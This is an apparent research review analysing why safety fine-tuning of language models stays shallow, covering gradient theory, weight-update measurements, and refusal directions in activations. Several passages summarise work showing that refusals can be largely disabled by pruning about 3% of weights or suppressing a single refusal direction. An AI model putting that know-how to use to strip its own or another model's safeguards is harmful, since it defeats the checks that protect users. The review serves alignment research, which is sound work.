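Harm information governs learning because of how the gradient breaks up by position. The gradient of expected harm with respect to the model's weights θ is

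∇E[Harm(y)] = E[Harm(y) × ∇log P(y)],

and log P(y) is a sum of one term per token. Substituting the sum of moves for Harm(y) gives a product for every pair of a move and a token. If the move came before the token, it is a fixed number by the time the model picks the token, and the average of ∇log P for a token is always zero. If the move comes after the token, its own average is zero. Only the pairs at the same position survive:

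∇E[Harm(y)] = Σ_t E[Cov(h_t, ∇log P(y_t | y_{<t}))].

A position contributes to the gradient only to the extent that its token changes the expected harm. Young also shows that the size of this contribution is at most a constant times √I_t, where I_t is the harm information at position t, so a hundredfold decrease in I_t lowers the bound tenfold.

The zero-gradient theorem covers the extreme case where the first k tokens completely determine the harm. Then h_t cannot change after position k, so the covariance is zero and later positions contribute nothing to the gradient. The smallest such k is called the harm horizon. Young concludes that better optimization or more data cannot produce deep alignment under the standard objective, because that objective provides no training signal beyond the horizon.

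The theorem is correct, but its condition is strict. A language model gives every continuation some probability, so an opening determines how harmful the answer will be only if every possible continuation is equally harmful. In Qi and colleagues' table, the Llama base model produced harmful answers 16.4% of the time after "I cannot", so the condition fails even for refusals. It is more plausible late in a harmful answer, when all the dangerous information has already been given. Before that point, each further instruction may add to the harm, and stopping would still help.

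The two-token example also lies outside the theorem, because the second token does affect harm, but its training signal is weak because the model rarely reaches it. Suppose that each choice depends on one adjustable logit and that gradient descent lowers expected harm at a learning rate of 1, with no KL penalty. The refusal rate reaches 99% at about t = 130, when the chance of harm after a non-refusal has fallen only from 90% to 81%. That chance doesn't reach 50% until about t = 17,000, whereas it would have done so by t = 27 if the refusal rate had stayed at 50%. This is explaining away again, with the model's own sampling as the cause, but here more training does eventually produce a deeper change.

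*ShallowDefend* comes close to testing the horizon directly, because one version of its reward doesn't depend on the content of the reply. Training rewards the model for writing the right decision label, COMPLY or REFUSE, before its reply, as long as the reply isn't empty. The horizon account therefore predicts that the divergence will fade after the decision, as it did in the results described earlier. Rewarding the label was also enough to improve the replies. For Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, safe replies in multi-turn tests rose from 66.3% with the format alone to 90.4% after training, though refusals of harmless requests also rose, from 8.0% to 20.4% on one test. But even before training, the model gave a safe reply every time the label was REFUSE. It therefore had little left to learn about writing the replies, which would also make the divergence fade.

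### The best solution and the path to it

A gradient describes the next step of training. Where training would end up is a separate question, which the exact optimum of the RLHF objective answers. With −Harm as the reward, the base model as the reference and λ = 1/β as the weight on harm, that optimum is

P*(y) ∝ P_base(y) × e^(−λ Harm(y)).

Dividing it up token by token gives

P*(y_t | y_{<t}) = P_base(y_t | y_{<t}) × V(y_{≤t}) / V(y_{<t}),

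where V is the average of e^(reward/β) over the base model's continuations. If the reward depends only on the opening, V stays the same after the opening, the ratio is 1, and every later token keeps exactly its base-model probability. The optimum is then shallow, and no amount of training changes that.

If the reward also depends on what comes after the opening, the standard objective can asymptotically favor a deeper solution. In the two-token example with λ = 3, the optimal refusal rate rises from 50% to 87%, and the share of non-refusing answers that turn harmful drops from 90% to 31%. The penalty also keeps the refusal rate below 100%, so 13% of answers still reach the second choice and provide something to learn from.

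Young reaches a more pessimistic conclusion partly by assuming that λ is small. In that case, the divergence at each position is at most proportional to λ² I_t, so positions with little harm information stay near the base model. In the example, the approximation λ² I_t/2 is very accurate at λ = 0.1. At λ = 3, it gives 0.91 for the first position and 0.20 for the second, while the true divergences are 0.31 and 0.13. Safety training corresponds to a large λ. Raising a refusal rate from 5% to 95% shifts the log-odds by 5.9, which requires a λ of at least 5.9 when harm lies between 0 and 1.

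This theory and the measurements it is meant to explain also use different answers. Young averages the divergence over the model's own answers, while Qi and colleagues measured it along harmful answers from another model. In the example at λ = 3, the average divergence at the second position is only 0.13 because most answers have already ended in a refusal. Among answers that did not refuse, it is 1.0, three times the value at the first position. This optimum would therefore look deep along a harmful answer. The shallow profile that Qi and colleagues found suggests that either the reward depended little on what came after the opening, or training stopped well short of the optimum. Their measurement is consistent with both, but only the second explains the shallowness by learning speed.

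Another difficulty is that Young's main results treat each position as though it had its own parameters. A transformer shares weights across positions, so an update that makes "Sorry" more likely at position 1 also changes the predictions at position 50. In an appendix, Young accounts for this and finds that the divergence at late positions can be above zero, but that the changes beyond the harm horizon are uncorrelated with harm.

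That result follows from the definition of the horizon, because harm no longer varies beyond it and so nothing there can correlate with harm. A model that had learned to break off and apologize at every late position would satisfy the same equation. Young also predicts that the probability of returning to a refusal after a harmful beginning will stay near the base model's. This is a reasonable guess, but the proof doesn't establish it, and training on the opening tokens could also change behavior at later positions through shared weights. This may have happened in *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment*, where even the baseline training made unsafe tokens at positions 20 to 100 much less likely.

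The covariance formula also describes only training on answers sampled from the model itself, so the shallow pattern needs another explanation for SFT and DPO. SFT has a loss term for every token of the example, whether or not that token affects harm. In the Olmo 3 models, SFT accounted for nearly all of the fall in unsafe answers. DPO has the same theoretical optimum as RLHF but a different gradient, which lowers the probability of every token in the rejected answer, including late ones that the model would almost never reach by itself.

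### Later tokens that the base model already predicts

In *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment*, Bochen Lyu and colleagues begin with SFT and DPO. Their argument from autoregressive consistency relies on the idea that confident predictions are hard to change, which they use to bound how much the weights can influence late tokens.

A model converts its logits into probabilities p with the softmax function. Small changes in the logits change the probabilities through the matrix

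A = diag(p) − ppᵀ.

All the eigenvalues of A lie between 0 and 1, so the sum of its squared entries, which is the trace of A², is no larger than the trace of A. The trace of A is 1 − Σp_i². If the model gives the expected next token a probability above 1 − ε, this is at most 1 − (1 − ε)², which is less than 2ε. The norm of A is therefore below √(2ε). Suppose that C limits how strongly the weights can affect the logits. The chain rule then gives

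‖∇p‖ < C√(2ε).

At ε = 0.01 the limit is 0.14C, so a token that the model predicts with 99% confidence hardly responds to training. The gradient covers all the shared weights, so this result takes them into account, unlike Young's main results.

Real models are much less confident than that. Lyu and colleagues measured the probabilities that the base versions of Llama-2-7B and Llama-3.1-8B gave to each next token, using 256 harmful instructions, each paired with a refusal and a harmful answer. The probabilities rose sharply after the first few tokens and then leveled off at around 0.5. At ε = 0.5 the bound is C. But the norm of A can't exceed 0.5 for any set of probabilities, which gives a limit of C/2 without assuming anything about the model's confidence. The bound improves on this limit only when the model gives the next token a probability above 87.5%, so it is uninformative at the measured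 values. Lyu and colleagues say that the measurements support a softer version of their assumption but don't verify the strict one.

A weaker version of the argument can work even if the base model isn't confident about late tokens, provided it already continues refusals in the same proportions as the training data. The average gradient on the logits is the model's distribution minus the data's distribution, so training on late tokens would then change the model little. Suppose half the refusals in the training data continue with "help with that" and half with "assist with that", and the base model already gives each a probability of 0.5. Every example produces a gradient, but the gradients from the two kinds of example cancel on average. A mean probability of 0.5 isn't enough to establish that the distributions match. Tracking the late-token loss during SFT would be a better test, since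 the loss should barely fall if they do.

Even a strong gradient on late refusal tokens would mainly teach the model how to finish a refusal. DPO also trains on harmful answers, where late tokens with a probability of 0.5 can still have their probabilities changed a lot.

The paper also proves a theorem about many training steps, but it applies only up to a maximum learning rate that is inversely proportional to the number of steps K. With ten times as many steps, the maximum is a tenth as large, so the total distance the weights can move stays bounded however long training runs. Within that distance, predictions at late token positions provably stay close to the base model's. At a fixed learning rate, the theorem eventually stops applying as training gets longer, and the same equations allow those predictions to drift further with every step.

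Diffusion language models start with blanks and fill them in over a series of steps, in an order that can vary, rather than writing strictly from left to right. *A2D* (2025) measured the divergence between safety-trained and base versions of these models and found that it decayed over the steps, whatever the order of filling, so left-to-right writing can't be the whole cause. A broader idea of consistency still fits this result, since the first few filled positions may fix the direction of the rest. Harm information also fits, because Young's decomposition works for any order in which a model reveals the tokens.

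### A signal that gets weaker with position

Bach and colleagues treat shallow alignment as learning that started at every token position but finished only at the early ones. They give two reasons why training should be weaker at later positions. First, late tokens depend on a long context, which they argue dilutes the gradient. Second, early tokens influence everything after them, so the processing at early positions receives gradients from many later loss terms as well as its own.

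Neither reason is convincing as it stands. In a transformer, the gradient from the loss on token 100 reaches the weights directly through the computation at that position and doesn't have to pass back through the 99 earlier predictions. Gradients from later losses also flow into early positions, but they train those positions to provide useful context, not to output a refusal. Pretraining uses the same kind of loss on far longer texts, yet in Lyu and colleagues' measurements, the base models predicted later tokens better than the first ones.

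To find where learning is incomplete, Bach and colleagues counted base-favored tokens, which are tokens that the base model gives a higher probability than the safety-trained model does. In harmful contexts they found about 45 at early positions and 35 at later ones, compared with 30 and 25 in harmless contexts. The most frequent were punctuation, formatting marks and common words.

The definition makes these numbers hard to interpret. Probabilities sum to one, so if safety training makes any token more likely, it must make others less likely, and those others are then base-favored. In the burglary example, "Sure" is base-favored because training successfully lowered its probability from 0.60 to 0.01. Only a model identical to its base model would have no base-favored tokens. If the count measured unfinished learning, we would also expect it to be higher at late positions, but it is lower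 there. Bach and colleagues interpret the high early count as a sign of active competition between the old and new preferences and the lower late count as a sign of weak training, so they read the same measure in opposite ways at different positions.

Their follow-up results support the same conclusion. After extra training to correct the supposed gaps, base-favored tokens became more frequent in all four models they checked, even though the models had become harder to misuse. This frequency seems to track how far a model has moved from its base, much as KL divergence does. The original comparison also paired base Llama 3.1 with chat Llama 3, so some of the differences may come from the change of generation rather than from safety training.

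Unfinished learning is still a possible explanation. Late positions in Llama 3.1 8B changed somewhat, as one would expect if training stopped before learning finished. But shared weights would also produce a partial change, as would an objective whose optimum leaves late tokens nearly unchanged.

### What each explanation predicts for longer training

Under a harm horizon, where nothing after the opening affects the reward, more training should not make the safety behavior usefully deeper. A model could train on the same data and objective for a hundred times as many steps and be no more likely to recover from a harmful beginning, though its later predictions might still drift because of shared weights. In the milder case from the two-token example, later choices matter but the model seldom reaches them, so training should deepen the behavior slowly. The rate depends on how often the model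 fails to refuse, so progress should slow as the refusal rate approaches 100%.

Autoregressive consistency also allows safety training to change predictions of later tokens gradually, since each update can make those predictions slightly easier to change in the next. SFT on ordinary refusals should mainly change how the model completes refusals, and there is no particular reason for the changes to extend to harmful text. DPO should affect later tokens in harmful answers sooner, because its rejected answers contain them. But the DPO signal also fades as the margin between the preferred and rejected answers grows, and a model can widen that margin by changing only its predictions of the first few tokens.

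If late positions only lag behind early ones, as Bach and colleagues believe, they should catch up. As training continued, divergence near token 50 would follow the path that divergence near token 1 took earlier, and divergence would become more even across positions. This prediction is the closest to the speed explanation and the easiest to refute. If late divergence leveled off while the training loss was still falling, that would be strong evidence against the explanation.

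Rising late divergence would not be enough to confirm this hypothesis, because much of a model's divergence can be stylistic. Young suggests also measuring the probability of recovery tokens, such as "Sorry" or "I cannot", at late positions in harmful text. If only the divergence rises, the model has changed its style. If both rise with the same data and objective, the standard objective was already supplying a deeper signal, and earlier training stopped too soon for the model to learn from it.

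## Why the weight changes are small, and what pretraining already supplies

Safety fine-tuning can change a model's behavior a great deal while barely changing its weights. We would expect such small changes if training stopped before a slowly learned solution could form. But they could also occur because a penalty keeps the tuned model close to the base model, or because pretraining already supplies almost everything required for refusal.

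### How far the weights move

One of the clearest measurements comes from training a small model to avoid toxic language, a simpler task than refusing requests. In *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms*, Lee, Bai and colleagues (2024) applied DPO to GPT-2 medium (355 million parameters). The average toxicity score of its output fell from 0.453 to 0.208, yet all its weights kept a cosine similarity above 0.99 with their original versions, where 1 means that two vectors point in the same direction.

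Two vectors of equal length with a cosine similarity of 0.99 still differ by √(2 − 2 × 0.99), or about 14% of their length. But Lee and colleagues also reported an average norm difference below 0.00001, so the real changes were probably much smaller than the 0.99 threshold allows. The vectors that promote toxic words stayed almost the same, but small changes in many layers shifted the model's activations so that they triggered these vectors less.

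*How Does DPO Reduce Toxicity?* (Yang, Sondej et al., 2024) reports the same similarity of 0.99 for the output vectors of MLP neurons in larger models, including Llama-3.1-8B. A few toxic neurons accounted for only 2.5% to 24% of DPO's effect on toxicity, depending on the model. The rest came from small shifts across all the MLP neurons, so a small weight change can act through most of the network. Slightly more than half of these shifts were away from toxicity, and the others were toward it.

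In *Assessing the Brittleness of Safety Alignment via Pruning and Low-Rank Modifications*, Wei, Huang and colleagues (2024) searched Llama 2 chat models for weights that matter for refusing harmful requests but not for general ability. They found about 3% of the weights, or about 2.5% of the ranks when they searched the weight matrices by rank instead. Removing these largely disabled refusals and left most other abilities intact.

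The 3% covers only weights that the search found to matter for safety but not for general ability, so it doesn't measure the size of the safety update. The base model may already have used some of these weights, and safety training may have changed many of the weights that the search excluded. The excluded part could be large, because recognizing that a request is harmful takes much ordinary language understanding.

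### How many directions the changes use

In *What Makes and Breaks Safety Fine-tuning?*, Jain, Lubana and colleagues (2024) studied how safety fine-tuning changes a model's weights. They trained a small transformer on an artificial language in which each instruction paired an operation with an object, as "design" can be paired with "bicycle" or "bomb". Some pairs counted as unsafe, and safety fine-tuning taught the model to answer these with a single "null" token, which represented a refusal.

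They then subtracted the MLP weights before safety training from the weights after it. The difference acted mainly through a few directions. It responded strongly to unsafe inputs and hardly at all to safe ones, and its output was nearly perpendicular to what the original weights could produce. When the model was instead trained further on ordinary instructions, the output of the weight change was much less perpendicular. Checks on Llama models supported parts of this account.

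The simplest update of this kind has rank 1. Let h be the direction in the activations that signals a harmful request, and r a direction that leads to a refusal. The update

ΔW = r hᵀ

turns an input x into r multiplied by h · x, the strength of the harmfulness signal in x. If the signal is absent, the update does nothing. A change like this just connects two things that the model already has.

The training data may explain the low rank here even if learning speed played no part. Every unsafe example had the same correct answer, a null token, so one output direction was enough. Jain and colleagues chose this answer because real chat models also refuse in very similar words, so repetitive data could have the same effect in practice.

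Low-rank updates also work for tasks other than safety. A rank-1 LoRA update to a matrix with 4,096 rows and columns has 8,192 adjustable numbers, while the full matrix has 16.8 million. A task's intrinsic dimension is the smallest number of adjustable quantities that still gives good results, and for fine-tuning it can be far below the number of weights. *The Path Not Taken* (Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) cites a report that even rank-1 LoRA can match full training in reinforcement learning. If ordinary tasks need so few directions, a low-rank safety update is weak evidence that safety training in particular took a shortcut.

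Unrestricted training doesn't necessarily produce a low-rank update, even when one would be sufficient. *Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models* measured the updates in four models trained by reinforcement learning or preference methods and found average ranks between 99.2% and 99.8% of the maximum. One of the four was Tulu 8B, a general chat model trained with DPO.

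This result and Jain and colleagues' finding of a few directions can both be right, although they seem to conflict. A matrix with a single nonzero entry in each row and column has full rank, so a sparse update can easily have full rank too. Rounding the stored weights also adds noise, which can raise the measured rank of even a rank-1 update close to the maximum. Measuring the stable rank of the same updates would show whether a few directions dominate.

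### Why so many weights seem not to change

*Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models* also counted the changed weights in a larger group of ten models. Reinforcement learning and preference methods left 68.5% to 96% of the weights unchanged, while SFT left 6% to 15% unchanged. Later work traced much of this effect to the way computers store weights, so the counts are weaker evidence than they seem that reinforcement learning picks out a small part of the network to change.

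Most language models use a number format called BF16, which keeps two or three significant digits. A change smaller than about 1/256 of a weight's size usually disappears in rounding. For a weight of 0.01, that limit is about 0.00004, which is 13 times a typical step at a learning rate of 0.000003.

In *Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL*, Miahi and Belilovsky (2026) trained five models on mathematics at that learning rate. At each step, about 99% of the weights had a nonzero gradient, but about 99% of the BF16 values did not change. The training software also keeps a more precise copy of the weights, in which small steps can add up until they change the BF16 values.

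Zhu and colleagues tested the rounding explanation by raising the learning rate, and most of the sparsity disappeared. They also corrected the earlier paper's measurement, which had treated two weights as equal if they differed by no more than 0.00001 and so missed some real changes to very small weights. With an exact comparison, they found that reinforcement learning left 36% to 92% of the weights unchanged, while SFT left 0.6% to 18.8% unchanged.

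Which weights change visibly depends on more than rounding, and the structure left by pretraining seems to play a part. Zhu and colleagues compared five models that different teams had trained from the same starting point, with different data and methods. To measure the overlap between two runs, they divided the number of weights that changed in both by the number that changed in at least one. The overlap averaged 0.58 for one group of attention weights, compared with 0.43 if the same share of weights had changed at random. When they rotated the weights without changing what the model computes, the overlap no longer exceeded chance.

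*Sparsity Curse* (2026) compared the updates themselves by cosine similarity and concluded that different reinforcement learning runs find different shortcuts, whereas SFT runs move along shared directions. This finding is consistent with the overlap, because two runs can change the same weights by different amounts and in opposite directions.

Nearly all of this evidence comes from training on mathematics and code. In the Olmo 3 models, SFT accounted for almost all of the drop in unsafe answers, and SFT updates are usually dense. The sparsity of reinforcement learning updates may therefore have little to do with how models learn most of their refusals.

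### Whether training runs out of steps

A short training run limits how far the weights can move because the optimizer, Adam, limits the size of each step. Adam divides a running average of each weight's gradient by the square root of a running average of the squared gradient, then multiplies the result by the learning rate to get the step. If the gradient stays constant, the ratio is 1 and the step equals the learning rate. If the gradient keeps changing sign, the average gradient shrinks and so does the step. *Adam* (2014) therefore gives the learning rate as an approximate upper limit on each step.

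With 1,000 steps at a learning rate of 0.00001, a weight can move by roughly

1,000 × 0.00001 = 0.01

at most. The limit is approximate because a step can briefly exceed the learning rate when large gradients follow a long quiet period. Miahi and Belilovsky built an extreme case of this and got a step 6.6 times the learning rate, but they expect realistic training to stay near or below 1. Many runs also lower the learning rate as they go. A steady decline to zero would halve the limit to 0.005.

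In the five language models that Miahi and Belilovsky measured, the median weight had a size between 0.010 and 0.018, so a distance of 0.01 over 1,000 steps could in principle double a typical weight or reduce it to zero. The weight would move that far only if its gradient had the same sign at every step. If the sign were random at each step, the typical distance would be √1,000 × 0.00001, or about 0.0003, which is 3% of a weight of 0.01.

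Even a change of 0.0003 per weight could be enough for a simple refusal. In a matrix with 4,096 rows and columns, the rank-1 update r hᵀ turns a harmfulness signal of strength 1 along h into a refusal signal of strength 1 along r. If r and h have length 1 and are spread evenly over their entries, each of those entries is 1/64 in size, so each entry of the update is 1/4,096, or about 0.00024. That changes a typical weight by about 2%. With a consistent gradient, Adam could make this update in about 25 steps.

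A run of 1,000 steps could move the weights about 40 times that far, so small changes don't show that training reached a limit on how far it could move them. Training could still have stopped too early for a slower solution to develop. Once the quick connection has removed most of the loss, the weights may have plenty of distance left to move but no consistent gradient toward that solution.

Reinforcement learning usually has a tighter limit on how far weights can move. In Miahi and Belilovsky's runs, 400 steps can move a weight by at most about 0.0012, roughly a tenth of a typical weight's size. Learning rates above about 0.000005 made their training unstable, so taking larger steps is not an easy way to remove the limit.

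Longer runs change more weights. *Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models* tracked one run over time, and the share of unchanged weights fell, then leveled off at about 80%. *Sparsity Curse* also found that the share fell gradually. In Zhu and colleagues' comparison, two models from a project that trained for more than 3,000 steps had 36% and 38% of their weights unchanged, while three others from the same starting point had 46% to 54%. But DeepSeek-R1-Zero, a reasoning model trained for about 8,000 steps, had 86% unchanged by the earlier measure.

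The share of unchanged weights would fall with further training if the original run had stopped too early, but it would also fall if small updates added up until they passed the rounding threshold, even if the model learned nothing new. The extra weight changes would show that training had stopped too early only if they came with better behavior on the same training data.

Lee and colleagues trained GPT-2 until the loss on held-out examples stopped improving, after about 6,000 pairs, and the weights had still barely moved. Because the run didn't end at a preset number of steps, a fixed limit on training can't explain the small change. The loss would also stop improving for a while if a quick solution had removed most of it and a slower one had not yet formed, so a fast solution can explain the result.

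### Whether a penalty holds the weights in place

Yang and colleagues suggested that the near-perfect similarity in their toxicity experiments probably came from DPO's KL regularization. This is a reasonable guess, but they did not test it by removing the regularization.

*Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models* compares GRPO training of Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct with and without a KL penalty. Training left 69.8% of the weights unchanged with the penalty and 68.8% without it. SimPO, a preference method that uses no reference model, left 86.5% of the weights unchanged in a different model. An explicit penalty therefore seems to have little effect on how many weights change, though it could still affect how far they move, which these percentages don't measure.

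The source of the training examples mattered much more. After SFT on correct answers that the model had written itself, 91.2% of the weights were unchanged, compared with less than 8% after DPO on answers unlike the model's own. The researchers attribute this to a model needing little adjustment to learn from text to which it already assigns high probability. Differences in learning rate may explain part of the gap, since reinforcement learning typically uses lower rates than SFT.

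Zhu and colleagues give a related argument for why reinforcement learning keeps a model close to its starting point even without a penalty for moving away. Each update uses answers from the current model or a recent version of it, and they prove that one such update can change the output distribution only slightly. The proof doesn't limit the total change over many updates, so thousands of them could still move the model far from where it started.

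A penalty on outputs poorly explains why safety training changes the weights so little. Behavior can still change a lot under the penalty if the reward is strong enough, and the penalty doesn't restrain the weights directly.

### What a model has before it learns to refuse

The simplest explanation for the small update is the superficial alignment hypothesis, which is that alignment training mostly selects a style for expressing what the model already knows. If this is true, the weights don't have to change much. Applied loosely, though, the hypothesis would explain almost any fine-tuning that works with little data.

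Li and Kim (2026) propose a narrower version in *Superficial Safety Alignment Hypothesis*. In their account, the model can already carry out harmful requests, and safety training has to teach it to choose between fulfilling a request and refusing it, along with a few standard ways to refuse. The model needs no new knowledge for this, and the wording of a refusal hardly depends on the request.

To test this, Li and Kim compared a model's activations for a harmful request alone with its activations for the same request followed by a refusal or a compliant opening. In safety-trained models, the request alone was closer to the version with the refusal at every layer. In models without safety training, it was closer to the compliant version. This supports the idea that the model chooses before it writes anything. It doesn't show that the choice was easy to learn, or that the model would make it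 again in the middle of a harmful answer. Li and Kim extend the hypothesis to say that safety training should teach a model to make this choice again at every step.

Li and Kim also removed units from a model and measured what it lost, and found that only 1.3% to 1.4% of the units served safety exclusively. Like Wei and colleagues' 3%, this figure describes what the finished model relies on. They also trained LLaMA-7B by updating only 20% of its parameters, chosen because they seemed redundant, and this was enough for alignment. But 20% of that model is well over a billion parameters, which leaves a lot of room for a complicated solution.

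If pretraining supplies what refusal needs, the base model should already distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones. In an exploratory study, Maruyama and Pace looked for when this ability appears, using 39 checkpoints of Olmo 3 7B that ran from the start of pretraining to the finished instruction-following model. At each checkpoint, they averaged the layer 15 activations for harmful requests in seven categories, such as violence and financial crime, and subtracted the average for harmless requests. They called the results harmfulness directions.

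Their first test was misleading. They evaluated the directions by AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen harmful request gets a higher score than a randomly chosen harmless one, where 0.5 is guessing. The AUROC was already above 0.9 near the start of pretraining, when the model had learned almost nothing. Harmful and harmless requests use different vocabulary, and even random weights preserve some of that difference, so the high AUROC could come from particular words.

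When Maruyama and Pace reworded the test requests, the early scores dropped to between about 0.6 and 0.8 and then improved unevenly with training. In another test, the harmless requests had the same structure as the harmful ones but different content. The untrained model scored close to chance on this test, and the scores rose more steadily.

Directions from about step 80,000 onward also worked on later checkpoints, including those after safety training. Step 80,000 is less than a tenth of the way to step 900,000, the last checkpoint the researchers sampled from the first stage of pretraining. The timing is uncertain because this comparison used the original test, where word choice can inflate the score. But a second result points to a similar time. When the researchers added directions from different checkpoints to the finished model's activations, only those from about step 100,000 onward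 influenced how often it refused, and the effect was modest but predictable.

Much of what safety training needs may therefore exist long before it starts, though not all of it in final form. The harmfulness directions shifted sharply between the base model and the SFT checkpoint, and the post-SFT directions controlled refusal much more strongly than those from pretraining. Olmo 3's SFT covers far more than safety, so general instruction training could have caused some of the shift.

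Du, Li and colleagues (2025), in *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs*, tested transfer from base to tuned models more directly. They calculated a refusal direction in the base version of Llama-3.1-8B, in an SFT model another organization trained from it, and in Meta's instruction-following version. Then they added each direction to the tuned models' activations on 100 harmless requests and counted the refusals.

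| Source of the direction | SFT model refuses | Meta's instruct model refuses |
|---|---|---|
| none added | 1% | 0% |
| base model | 85% | 8% |
| SFT model | 100% | 98% |
| Meta's instruct model | not tested | 100% |

The base model's direction also barely reduced refusals of harmful requests in either tuned model. By contrast, a direction for truthfulness worked almost equally well whether it came from the base model or the tuned one. Later training apparently preserves the model's representation of truthfulness but changes how it produces refusals.

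This counts against a strong version of the sufficiency explanation, in which training only strengthens a refusal direction that the base model already uses. But the SFT model's direction worked almost perfectly in Meta's model, even though two organizations had trained the models separately. Du and colleagues also cite earlier research in which directions from tuned models worked in base models. Most likely, the base model already has components that can produce a refusal, and safety training learns a new way to activate them. The direction calculated from the base model may mostly reflect the content of the requests rather than refusal, since that model refused only 21% of the harmful ones.

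A new connection between existing parts would fit both the small weight changes and the few directions that Jain and colleagues found. It would also explain why the solution is learned quickly. So evidence that pretraining supplies the parts doesn't refute the speed hypothesis. But the hypothesis also requires that there be a slower, deeper solution that more training would reach.

### Fine-tuning with fixed features

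If the necessary parts already exist, fine-tuning might use them without changing how they work. A linear approximation describes this case. Let f(x) be some output of the model, such as the log-odds of beginning the answer to request x with "Sorry". For a small change from the pretrained weights θ₀ to new weights θ,

f(x; θ) ≈ f(x; θ₀) + ∇f(x; θ₀) · (θ − θ₀).

The gradient ∇f(x; θ₀) lists how strongly each weight affects the output at the start of fine-tuning. In this approximation, it acts as a fixed set of features for x. When plain gradient descent corrects the output on a training example x′, the output on x changes in proportion to the kernel

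K(x, x′) = ∇f(x; θ₀) · ∇f(x′; θ₀).

Suppose a model has only two weights, and the gradient of f is (1, 0.2) for one harmful request, (0.8, 0.3) for another, and (0.1, 1) partway through a harmful answer, where f is now the log-odds of turning to a refusal. The kernel of the first request is 1.04 with itself, 0.86 with the second request, and 0.30 with the unfinished answer. Each update on the first request therefore affects the second 83% as much as it affects the first, but affects the unfinished answer only 29% as much.

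These percentages stay fixed as long as the approximation holds. If the first updates on clean refusals do little to help the model recover from a bad beginning, later updates on them will also do little. Some combinations of examples may still take much longer to learn than others, so the model can improve slowly for a long time, but it does so with the features it had at the start and cannot develop a new way of detecting harm.

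The kernel approximation excludes changes in the gradients, and a true second stage of learning depends on those changes. In the earlier two-path example, the product of two small weights caught up with the direct path only because each weight increased the other's gradient. If the gradients had stayed fixed at their starting values, the product would have remained 5,000 times slower.

*A Kernel-Based View of Language Model Fine-Tuning* (Malladi, Wettig and colleagues, 2022) tested this description on 14 language tasks. Fine-tuning often followed kernel dynamics when the task was phrased as predicting a missing word. The paper also extended the theory to Adam and used it to propose why training in a small subspace works so well. *Helpful or Harmful Data?* (2024) uses the same approximation in place of fine-tuning because it takes less compute, and cites evidence that the two perform similarly.

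It is less clear whether safety fine-tuning works this way. The kernel results come from tasks that required short predictions, often with few examples, while safety training uses long answers and often thousands of examples. In Jain and colleagues' experiments, adding more of the same weight update kept strengthening refusal, roughly as it would in a linear model, but the experiments tested only one line through the space of possible weights.

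The shifts in the harmfulness and refusal directions suggest the opposite, because post-training that changes these directions substantially has probably changed some of the model's features too. But the models in those comparisons had again received general instruction training along with safety training, so safety training alone may not explain the shifts. A direct test would calculate the kernel on harmful requests and partly written harmful answers before and after safety training alone. If the kernel hardly changed, a longer run of the same training would be unlikely to produce a new mechanism.

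### Tests that could separate the explanations

A weight update may be small because the training budget was short, because a penalty limited the change, or because pretraining had already supplied what was needed. A single measurement of the update's size cannot show which explanation is correct, but the three predict different results when the training changes.

| Change to the training | If steps are the limit | If a penalty is the limit | If pretraining is sufficient |
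|---|---|---|---|
| Many more steps on the same data and objective | Weights keep moving and safety keeps improving | Movement levels off, at a point that depends on the penalty | Weights may drift, with little change in safety |
| No penalty, same number of steps | Little difference | Larger changes | Little difference |
| Start from an early pretraining checkpoint | Similar limit on movement | Similar limit on change in outputs | Refusal takes more steps or a larger update |

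All these tests should compare the higher-precision copies of the weights, not the rounded ones, and report distance and stable rank as well as the share of weights that changed. Otherwise, the effect of a higher learning rate could be mistaken for a different kind of solution.

Olmo 3's public checkpoints make the last test practical. Researchers could give the same safety training to a checkpoint from before step 80,000 and to several later ones, and record how many steps each needs to reach the same refusal rate. The early checkpoint would be worse at language, so it might need more training for any task. To control for this, researchers could also teach each checkpoint an unrelated habit, such as answering questions about cooking in rhyme. If safety became easier to learn at about the time the harmfulness directions stabilized, and the control task didn't, that would be good evidence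 that the update is small because pretraining has already supplied most of what the model needs to refuse.

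## Why refusal often depends on one direction in the activations

Researchers find a refusal direction by subtraction, usually at one layer and just before the model writes the first token of its answer:

ρ = mean activation on harmful requests − mean activation on harmless requests.

A direction in the activations counts as a refusal direction only if moving the activations along it changes whether the model refuses. In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (2024), Arditi and colleagues found that one such direction often largely determines whether a model refuses. Strengthening it made chat models refuse even harmless requests, and suppressing it made them refuse harmful ones less often.

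A fast solution could produce a dominant direction, but so could refusals that all start with the same words, however long training lasted.

### Recognizing harm and refusing

The subtraction mixes the model's recognition that a request is harmful with its tendency to refuse, because the two go together on most requests. Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025) separated the two in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* by studying harmful requests that a model answered and harmless ones that it refused.

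One study compared activations at the last token of the request with activations a few formatting tokens later, just before the answer. In three chat models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, activations at the end of the request mostly grouped by whether the request was harmful, even when the model refused a harmless request or answered a harmful one. Just before the answer, they grouped by whether the model was about to refuse, although in Llama 2 this appeared only in the later layers.

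An intervention by Zhao and colleagues supported the distinction between the harmfulness and refusal directions. They added a question to harmless requests, asking whether the request could cause harm, to which the right answer is "No". Moving the activations along the harmfulness direction made the models answer that it could, but moving them along the refusal direction still produced "No". The second result is ambiguous because a refusal might also start with "No", but the two directions clearly had different effects.

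Harmfulness directions also varied more between risk categories than refusal directions did. This fits the earlier idea that safety training mainly connects existing signals of harm to refusal, with several harmfulness directions leading to the same output.

Zhong and Li (2026), in *Refusal Lives Downstream of Persona in Chat Models*, found that whether the refusal direction affects the answer also depends on a separate direction in the late layers, which represents the persona the model has adopted.

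### How many directions refusal uses

Safety training can also create smaller directions with other roles. Pan, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *The Hidden Dimensions of LLM Alignment*, trained Llama 3.1 8B Instruct to refuse harmful requests disguised in various ways. They fitted a linear map to the change in activations at each layer and split it into perpendicular components. The largest component predicted whether the model would refuse. Smaller ones responded to features such as hypothetical stories and role-play, and some of these influenced the largest.

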